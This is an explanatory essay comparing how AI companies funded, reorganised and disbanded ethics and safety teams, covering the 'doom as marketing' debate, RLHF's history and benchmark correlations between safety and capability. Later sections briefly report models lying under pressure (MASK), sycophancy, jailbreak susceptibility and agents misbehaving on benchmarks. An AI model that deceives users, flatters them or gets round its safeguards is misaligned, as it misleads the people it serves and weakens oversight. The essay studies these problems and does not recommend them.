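Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is probably the nearest thing to an ethics team at a company whose founders were mainly worried about catastrophic risk. It studies how people use AI and how that use may affect mental health, jobs and elections. In December 2025 the team had nine of the company's more than 2,000 employees, according to The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*.

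The team's leader, Deep Ganguli, described the job as finding and publishing "inconvenient truths" about AI that companies have reasons to withhold. The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* found no direct equivalent at OpenAI or Meta. Gebru's team did similar work at Google, but Ganguli's team published with its employer's approval, at least in publicly known cases.

The team publishes a lot for a group of nine. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* lists 25 posts by the team, compared with 51 by Alignment, 38 by the Frontier Red Team and 35 by Interpretability. The 25 posts are about 11 percent of the 221 by the seven teams on the page. Counting posts is a crude measure, since a short note counts as much as a year's research, and publishing is a larger part of this team's job than of some others'. Still, the count suggests that Anthropic was not hiding the team.

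In March 2026 Anthropic combined its Societal Impacts team with the Frontier Red Team and its economic researchers to form the Anthropic Institute, led by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. The company said it was expanding all three teams. The new staff included Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, and Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, who would lead work on AI and the rule of law.

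Like Google later that year, Anthropic placed a group that studied present and catastrophic harms in the part of the company that deals with the outside world. Google's staff feared a demotion, while Anthropic presented its change as a promotion. Anthropic's claim is more believable because a founder took charge and the company said the institute would use information that only the builders of advanced AI have. It will take longer to see whether the institute publishes findings that embarrass Anthropic.

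Anthropic was also hiring people to stop the misuse of its models. In July 2026 it had 32 such vacancies, more than three times the number of people on the Societal Impacts team in December. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that they included analysts for nuclear weapons and explosives, and others for financial scams and cybercrime. Scams already harm people, so AI developers do hire staff to address present harms, though often under the name of safety or enforcement. Counting only ethics teams would miss these staff.

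OpenAI's present-harm staff may have fared badly, but there is no good evidence that they fared worse than the people working on catastrophic risk. Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, and Andrea Vallone, who led its research on mental health, had both left by August 2026. OpenAI had also lost leaders of its alignment, readiness and safety systems work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* counted Bakalar among a series of departing "safety leaders", a fair grouping because the difference between the two kinds of work mattered little there.

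### The argument for embedding

Companies justified breaking up both kinds of team in almost the same way, saying that the work belonged closer to the people building the products or models. Montgomery told Microsoft's ethics staff that more of the effort would go into individual product teams and that the "central hub" would give up some of its responsibilities. When OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026, Mark Chen wrote that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, 2026). Google and Meta had made similar arguments.

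A reason that companies gave to both kinds of team cannot explain why their standing differed, but it might still justify the individual decisions. A reviewer who first sees a product a week before release can ask for a delay or a warning, whereas a specialist who has worked with the engineers for months can get them to change the training data while that is still easy. The Next Web added that a central team can become a place where a company files warnings and then ignores them.

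The most detailed evidence that spreading safety work across teams can help comes from Google DeepMind. In 2024 its existential-risk team did much of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models. By July 2026 the work had spread to "a huge number of teams across Google", according to Shah and Farquhar, who are on the central team.

Shah and Farquhar give the example of probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding probes to Gemini, Google's main AI model, meant changing many parts of the software that runs it, which a research team could hardly have done alone. They credit the framework with getting Google to start on such protections well before it needed them. The team also worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into the AI agents the company uses internally.

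The central team also changed its research. It used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future dangers. By 2026 its members thought today's models were probably similar enough to the ones they worried about, and they began to work with the Gemini teams and try their ideas in the product.

This account comes from people with an interest in describing their work as a success, and they published it alongside a recruitment notice. It also supports embedding with a central team still in place, since Shah and Farquhar's team kept its own staff and research programme while other groups took on more of the work. Meanwhile, the framework went through several revisions, which added a section on misaligned models and later one on harmful manipulation. If Google had divided all the researchers among its product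 groups, it is unclear who would have had the time or responsibility to write these revisions.

In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed down its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, the company could still restrain itself without that team. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and a week or two is far too short to judge a new arrangement. The company also still had the framework for such decisions that the team had worked on.

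### The argument for a central team

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, visited Microsoft some years before the layoffs and found ethical principles embedded across the company. She believed Microsoft had meant well, but she told Meyer that the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without a central team.

She gave no measurements, but the work could plausibly fade. If a company moves 20 ethics specialists into 20 product groups, each specialist gets a manager whose main job is to release a product. When a specialist leaves, the manager can hire an engineer instead, and probably nobody outside the group will notice. By contrast, executives, journalists and the remaining staff can all see when a central team shrinks from 30 people to seven.

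A central team can also see problems that recur across products. A former member of Ethics & Society told Platformer that the team had explained Microsoft's principles to product staff and written rules where none existed. A specialist attached to one product could also write such rules, but has less reason to, and other groups have less reason to follow them.

Critics of OpenAI's merger argued that safety staff under a research leader would have less leverage to delay a release. The Next Web argued that regulators and employees could hold a named team like Preparedness responsible for a bad decision, which is harder when responsibility is divided among senior staff in several groups.

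The central teams' record is not particularly good, however. Employees said that Microsoft did not adopt the main safeguards that Ethics & Society proposed for Bing Image Creator, and that OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests for more computing power. If a company's leaders do not want to listen, a separate team puts its members in a better position to object but does little else.

Some of the work continued after companies closed or split their teams. Microsoft's full-time responsible AI staff grew after it eliminated Ethics & Society. Google (2026) wrote that its AI launches still went through expert review, two years after it split up its Responsible Innovation team. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither shows how often a review changed a product. Still, they are evidence against the idea that "embedding" is always a euphemism for closing a team down.

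The most useful evidence would be a record of what happened to the people who moved. Microsoft's argument would look sound if most of the staff it transferred in 2022 were still doing ethics work two years later, with enough authority to change products, but Bryson would be right if most had moved into ordinary product jobs. Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI have not published such records. Outsiders could also ask whether Google's responsibility team, which no longer belongs to DeepMind, still gets to test new models early enough to change them.

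## Did it matter which harms each team talked about?

Companies gave much the same reasons for breaking up both kinds of team, but the teams had raised different kinds of problems. Critics of the industry think this explains much of the difference in their standing, because an ethics team's findings can embarrass its employer or cost it money, while its employer can tolerate a safety team's warnings and may even profit from them. This argument is plausible for some of the ethics teams but much less so for the safety teams.

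The two fields did write about different things, at least in published research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers were mostly about anticipating what more capable systems might do. Although the two camps quarreled in public, about 95 percent of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field, and only 32 openly attacked it.

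### Blame and evidence

A finding of present harm usually identifies a product, the people it hurts and the company responsible. Microsoft's memo about Bing Image Creator, for example, identified the product and the artists it might hurt. Once a team has put such a finding in writing, the company can no longer say it didn't know. If somebody sues, a court may order the company to hand over the document.

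Two American jury verdicts in March 2026 showed how expensive such documents can be, though the cases concerned social media and not AI. In New Mexico, jurors decided that Meta should pay $375 million for failing to protect users from child predators, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The next day a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. Meta owed 70 percent, or $4.2 million, and Google owed the rest (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The Los Angeles jurors had heard that Meta's internal communications compared the platform's effects to pushing drugs and gambling. They treated Meta's awareness of these effects as support for liability, according to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026).

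Some of the damaging material came from Meta's own research. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Currier, 2026) reproduces a CNBC article on the verdicts. According to the article, Facebook hired social scientists more than a decade ago, partly to show that it took the risks of its products seriously, and their work "can become a liability".

Lawyers understood the problem long before these trials. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes typical legal advice that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later implicate the company. It also cites Grimshaw v. Ford, a lawsuit over the Ford Pinto, as a case that a company lost after discussing risks internally. The paper proposes requiring all AI developers to document their risks, so that a company would gain less by avoiding the subject.

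An ethics team can also save its employer from lawsuits, and a record that the company found and fixed a problem is useful in court. The team is a legal danger mainly to a company that doesn't intend to follow its advice, because a record that the company found a problem and released the product anyway is much worse than no record.

No public document shows that any of the companies closed an ethics team to stop it from producing evidence. Transferring the staff would have done little to prevent that, since they could still produce evidence by writing emails in their new jobs. The 2026 verdicts also came too late to influence the closures.

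Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru fits the argument better, because Google tried to control what she published. But the best-known victim in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper was harmed by an error in Facebook's software, not Google's. The paper was awkward for Google mainly because it criticised a line of research that was central to the company's business, as MIT Technology Review (2020) pointed out.

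### Doom as marketing

The critics also argue that warnings about future systems are not about anyone who has already been hurt or any product that a court could penalise. These warnings imply that the technology is immensely powerful, which investors and customers may be glad to hear. And a company can argue that if somebody is going to build the dangerous system anyway, the most careful developer should build it first.

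Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated decisions, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that worrying about extinction costs a company nothing in the near term. They reason that its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if AI wipes out humanity. Meanwhile, the company can point to its safety research as proof of responsibility.

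Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, objects mainly to the boast implied by the warnings. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that the warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. Bender's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces such claims to the 1950s, when the researchers who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" needed a label that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from a rival field, cybernetics.

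*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. Tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, while AI executives, on this account, talk about a much larger harm that hasn't happened yet. Kayser-Bril notes that a 2021 European Commission document on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president repeated the industry's extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril suspects that the companies wanted to weaken the EU's AI Act, which was then under negotiation and later passed, but thinks they more likely seized on a convenient story than secretly agreed on one.

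In May 2023, more than 350 people signed a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* lists Sam Altman and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, among them. Scott's signature is particularly helpful to the critics because he was also one of the executives whose pressure to ship OpenAI's models quickly had led Microsoft to transfer most of its Ethics & Society team.

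But most leaders of the companies that cut ethics teams did not talk this way. Satya Nadella told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, then running Amazon, called the idea overhyped in 2018. Their companies owned four of the seven ethics teams. Fear of extinction, real or professed, is unlikely to have led these companies to neglect present harms.

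Elon Musk is an exception. About four months after Twitter dismissed its ethics team, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

### The safety researchers' reply

In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. They believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and they and others were warning about it years before today's AI companies existed, when they had nothing to sell. They told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Dario Amodei against making models ever larger. They conclude that the race to build such systems should stop, a message no company would choose to advertise itself.

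Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that the companies consistently play up the danger. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. But when he spoke to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other problems, most of which an ethics team would recognise, and left out extinction. In any case, they argue, knowing an executive's motives would not tell us how a superhuman machine would behave.

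Safety researchers have also quit over their concerns, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely.

This is a good defence of the researchers but a weaker one of their employers. A company can hire people who sincerely fear its technology because their fear is useful to the company. Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with the companies about the extra premise the marketing argument needs, which is that somebody will build the system whatever happens. Loi and colleagues call that premise "technological determinism". Hinton accepted a version of it when he told CNN that he had not signed the call for a pause because Chinese researchers would carry on if Americans stopped, as Korn reported in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*.

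What a company does when caution costs it money is better evidence than what it says. By Kayser-Bril's account, none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter paused. By contrast, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because the model was so capable. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats even this as "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase the computer engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s to complain about IBM's aggressive sales technique of making customers nervous about buying its rivals' machines. The comparison is poor because Anthropic was warning people about its own model and giving up sales. The publicity may have been worth more than the sales, but outsiders can't tell.

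### Hinton's comparison

Shortly after leaving Google, Hinton was unusually blunt in publicly ranking the two kinds of harm. He said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, according to Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*.

Whittaker, who had left Google in 2019 after organising protests there, found the remark "stunning". She said present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and that Hinton meant the harms were not existential to him. She also saw no evidence that current models were conscious, and thought fear of the models distracted people from the few corporations that controlled the technology.

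Whittaker also complained that she had not seen Hinton support Gebru or Margaret Mitchell in their disputes with Google. Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had stayed silent during a decade in a position of power at Google (Fortune, 2023). Whittaker added that the people who raised concrete concerns first were mostly women, particularly women of colour, and that the public listened once a famous man agreed that something was wrong.

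Hinton's ranking follows from comparing expected harm. If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million. Counting a trillion people who might otherwise be born in future raises the number to about 10 billion. Either figure is far larger than the harm any biased loan model could cause.

Loi and colleagues object that the 1 percent is a judgement, often collected by surveying experts, rather than a measured frequency. They also deny that a large enough total can override somebody's rights. Present harms may also lead to disaster, for example if human rights abuses weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against larger threats.

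Their objection to counting future people matters less than it used to. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent within ten years implies 800 million expected deaths among people already alive. The 10 percent is still a guess, however, and Hinton's remark isn't evidence of how executives divided their budgets. He made it after leaving Google and more than two years after Google parted with Gebru.

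### An experiment on distraction

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes this position. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of doomsday distracts people.

They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants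 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

Reading about catastrophes raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably reduce their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, it also raised their ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

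One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. The drop was therefore probably due to chance, but the paper's title still slightly overstates the certainty of its results.

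*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to concerns about extinction, concludes from the experiment that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is a reasonable reading for public opinion, at least after one exposure to headlines. But the experiment doesn't show what happens inside a company, where an executive with 30 posts to fill has to choose between auditors and alignment researchers, even though members of the public can worry about both bias and extinction.

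Executives may not have faced that choice very often, though, because the ethics teams competed for money mainly with the rest of the business. Meta and Microsoft moved most of their ethics staff towards product work, and Twitter dismissed its team. There is no sign that any of the three companies spent the savings on research into extinction.

The experiment may even support the critics' argument about blame. If people think present harms are more likely, a company has more reason to fear a scandal about a biased product than a debate about superintelligence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from tests of campaign messages. They found that warnings of extinction had not produced a lasting public movement, while concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

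### The "woke" label

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, told Wired in early 2023 that people misunderstood ethics work as part of "some like, woke liberal agenda" when it was really scientific (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023). The label is damaging because it leads people to treat measurements as opinions. Outsiders could check whether Twitter's cropping software favoured some faces by running photographs through it, but an executive who regards the question as political has little reason to look at the results.

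Safety teams largely escaped this at first. A fairness audit identifies which groups get worse treatment, and race and sex are already subjects of political argument. Extinction would kill people of every party, so preventing it seemed politically neutral. Loi and colleagues consider this neutrality an illusion because it draws attention away from questions on which people disagree, but the appearance of neutrality probably helped the safety teams.

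It lasted until about October 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He meant that Anthropic was frightening the government into rules that suit the company, which is close to what critics on the left had been saying for two years. Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Judging by the headline of 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Anthropic was also already defending itself in October 2025 against the charge that its AI was woke.

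In February 2026 President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Gizmodo's *Trump Threatens Criminal Consequences for Anthropic Over AI Safety Guard Fight* attributes this to the company's refusal to drop safeguards that stopped the military from using its Claude model for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was known for its concern about extinction, but it got the label when its rules obstructed a powerful customer. The dispute was about current uses of its product, not alignment research.

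The label did far less harm at Anthropic than at Twitter. In March 2026 Anthropic said it was expanding its Societal Impacts team and its Frontier Red Team. Anthropic's leaders supported the staff, whereas Twitter's new owner wanted to get rid of the ethics team.

### Warnings about the company's own models

The history of two OpenAI teams is evidence against the critics' argument that talking about the distant future protected a team. Superalignment worked on systems that did not yet exist, so by that argument it should have been the safest team at OpenAI, but it lasted ten months. Preparedness, which could find that one of OpenAI's current models was too dangerous to release, lasted at least two years and may still exist.

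A likely reason is that research on future systems needs computing power now. Superalignment didn't blame any product in its warnings, but it competed with product teams for chips every quarter. When Leike resigned, he complained about OpenAI's priorities at the time, which was much closer to Gebru's complaint about Google than to a general warning about superintelligence. Both criticised what their own employer was doing, and that seems to have mattered more than the kind of harm they had in mind.

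Tests on current models also make the two kinds of finding less distinct. When OpenAI's staff found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in alignment tests, the result concerned a specific product and company, but the model had not been released, so it had not harmed anyone. A company can act on such a result without compensating anyone or admitting to past harm, which may make it easier to accept than a finding about a product already on sale. But early timing doesn't guarantee acceptance, since Microsoft's memo about Bing Image Creator also came before the product's launch.

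By September 2026, even a general warning of extinction could include criticism of a particular company. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said publicly that the chance of extinction within ten years was above 10 percent and that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Fortune (2026) reports that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell".

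Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling an airline passenger that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The warning may suggest that the technology is powerful, but it seems unlikely to be good publicity for the company that makes it.

There is no public sign that Anthropic punished Hubinger or Benton for what they said, whereas Google had parted with Gebru after much milder criticism. But Anthropic's founders already shared much of Hubinger's worry, while Google's managers did not share Gebru's concerns.

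## Did it matter how useful each team was to the business?

Usefulness to the business mattered, but it affected which tasks companies kept more than which teams they kept. Managers welcomed ethics and safety work that improved a product and resisted work that delayed one. RLHF, which began as alignment research, helped turn language models into chat assistants. OpenAI kept using RLHF but dissolved the team led by one of the method's inventors.

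### Selling ethics to product teams

Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the interviews may leave out some of the worst disputes.

Most interviewees found product teams friendly in conversation, but problems arose when a recommendation required time or money. Ali and colleagues identified three barriers.

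The first obstacle was the launch schedule. Senior managers set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided how to spend the time and money available. A product team could agree with a recommendation and still say it had no time to act on it. Product teams also tended to ask for advice late, often after training the model, when a serious change would mean redoing much of the work.

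The second barrier was that companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff rarely had a figure of their own. One interviewee had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. The intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and the intern never saw anyone prove this. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether they had to score 80 percent or 85, and there was often no legal or scientific answer.

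The third problem was constant reorganisation. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had little formal authority and depended on people they knew in other teams, so they lost some influence with every reorganisation.

These barriers made the work risky for the people doing it. A colleague's promotion might depend on a launch that an ethics specialist wanted to delay, and nobody could point to the harm the delay had prevented. One interviewee, whom the study calls Dave, had started the ethics work at a company and then left. Dave expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch, and saw no protection for anyone who reported one. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru.

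Many ethics staff responded by changing their vocabulary. One rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Blake Lemoine and other reviewers at Google relied on the same pitch. Dylan Baker, who had worked on the company's Ethical AI team, told Tech Brew that product teams had little incentive to change anything for ethical reasons, so the research tended not to affect products.

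Product managers were the people ethics staff most needed to persuade, but some may never have heard their case. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an ethics team at their company, though this is a tiny sample.

### Minimum viable ethics

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can offer customers. Minimum viable ethics is the narrow range of ethics work that gets done because it also serves a purpose the company already has. Their interviewees described three such purposes.

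Legal compliance was the most persuasive argument. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Some companies had whole teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer, because existing or expected laws required it.

Ethics teams could also win support by arguing that their work improved the product. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people is a bad product as well as a harmful one, and business customers may refuse to buy it. Staff at social media companies looked for ways to treat users more equally that would also keep those users on the platform. Some interviewees appealed to product quality as a tactic, but others sincerely believed that an ethical product and a good product were the same thing.

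The third purpose was handling crises. During elections, unrest or a wave of bad publicity, companies let ethics staff change models much more forcefully than usual. This power was temporary, but its results sometimes lasted. For example, one engineer's emergency method for sorting sensitive content grew into a broader project.

Work that served none of these purposes usually got little support. Some teams neglected research on explaining AI decisions, or on giving users more control, because compliance work took up their time. An engineer who wanted to promote good local content about civic life met resistance because so few posts were involved. A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix done if it hurt the product's results and addressed no legal risk in the near or medium term.

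The business arguments could also lead to bad ethics. A company can reduce its risk of embarrassment by blocking any output that contains certain words for social groups, but then its product hardly mentions those groups. Bender and colleagues had criticised filtering training data for a similar reason.

Ethics staff had more success measuring problems than fixing them. Measuring a problem has very little effect on a product team, whereas fixing it may mean losing users or missing a launch date. One team got a fairness measure into its company's standard testing software, but an interviewee said getting people to act on it was a separate matter. A company can therefore keep an ethics task going for years without changing much.

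The interviews ran from February to July 2023, during heavy layoffs, and several interviewees lost their jobs before or after taking part. At one company that had laid off a senior ethics employee, an interviewee continued some of the work as a volunteer. The company evidently still found the work useful, but not useful enough to pay a specialist to do it.

### How RLHF became part of the product

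RLHF was much easier to sell because customers could see the improvement. Researchers first used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and later to train language models to summarise text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project, and Jan Leike was one of its two leaders.

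GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote a list of other story assignments. They trained a new version, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers.
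2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 more requests, the reward model scored its answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85 percent of the time, give or take 3 points. When GPT-3's instructions included a few worked examples, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences,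 so InstructGPT had not just learned the tastes of the contractors who trained it.

It was also cheap. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, one of which is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640. The two main stages of further training took 4.9 and 60, together about 1.8 percent of that amount. This leaves out experiments and the contractors' pay. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, money spent on alignment currently did more good than money spent on larger models, an advantage few safety teams can offer their employers.

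Making a model safer may make it worse at other tasks, which researchers call an "alignment tax". InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, but its researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the third step. They warned that companies might not adopt a method with a high tax, which is why a bargain was necessary. Kate, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, made almost the same argument about ethics, but the alignment researchers could change the model themselves.

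RLHF did less to reduce the harms that ethics teams studied. Ouyang and colleagues, who cited Gebru's "Stochastic Parrots" paper on such harms, found that InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias. A model that follows instructions well is more useful to customers, including those who want to misuse it.

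Later in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods and a new set of conversations (OpenAI, 2022). People dispute how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one person credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of additional investment in AI and thought RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. A researcher who had worked on RLHF replied that ordinary training on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3.

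The other commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, whose erratic behaviour made it a poor product. Someone in the discussion guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, which would mean the method was very useful. But Sydney could also search the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it. The researcher still expected companies to adopt RLHF unless something simpler worked just as well. Both sides thought RLHF was useful to a business, but they disagreed about how hard it would have been to replace.

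RLHF's success did not protect the Superalignment team. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) calls Leike, one of the team's leaders, a co-inventor of RLHF and uses this to answer the suspicion that the leaders were defending obsolete jobs. Salib argues that Leike and Sutskever could easily have found prestigious, well-paid work making AI more capable, so their departures suggest sincere alarm. The departures also suggest that OpenAI valued what Leike had already invented more than the research he wanted to do next.

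### Safety scores that rise with capability

RLHF might have been an unusual piece of luck. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often safety and capability go together. It defined the term as presenting improvements in a model's general abilities as progress on safety.

The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and minus 100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. Two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure measures little that a capability test does not.

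| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises what is right in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82 percent |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81 percent |
| It answers very hard science questions, as a test bed for supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 78 percent |
| People prefer its answers | Chatbot Arena | 62 percent |
| It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33 percent |
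| It resists tricks people have written to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31 percent |
| It does not simply agree with the user | Sycophancy | −67 percent |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88 percent |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company that trains a larger model will usually score better on these benchmarks without paying for any safety research, and it can advertise the results. Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, which reported a high score on one part of a bias test as evidence of safety. The test's designers had included that part to check reading comprehension, and its correlation with capability was 77 percent.

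The results help explain why some safety work was popular with executives. Research that makes people prefer a model's answers serves the business directly. Ren and colleagues note that sceptics see alignment as "business alignment", meaning training models to do what customers will pay for, such as summarising documents and writing code.

But the results in the table do not divide neatly into ethics and safety. Models got better at recognising everyday ethics as capability rose, while results on several core concerns of safety teams, such as weapons knowledge and resistance to misuse, did not improve or got worse. The bias tests correlated only weakly with capability, so an ethics team could not rely on scaling up a model to reduce bias, just as a safety researcher could not rely on it to prevent jailbreaks.

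These figures are also limited as evidence of business value. Work that has a low correlation with capability can still be valuable to a company, since customers may pay for a chatbot that is hard to trick. The weapons result is true almost by definition, because the benchmark gives a model a lower score for knowing more. The study compared models from 2024 and earlier, which are far weaker than today's.

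Later studies gave mixed results on whether more capable models are safer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by asking models questions and then pressing them to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of about −0.6 between computing power and honesty. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, stronger models generally behaved more safely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports several benchmarks on which stronger models were easier to attack or misbehaved more.

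*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that even a single benchmark can give opposite impressions of how closely safety scores track a model's knowledge. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide which were unsafe. More knowledgeable models did better overall, with a correlation of 71 percent, but their ability to recognise the harmless records was only weakly correlated with knowledge, at 16 percent. That second correlation had been 85 percent across the first nine models tested, so stopping there would have led to the wrong conclusion.

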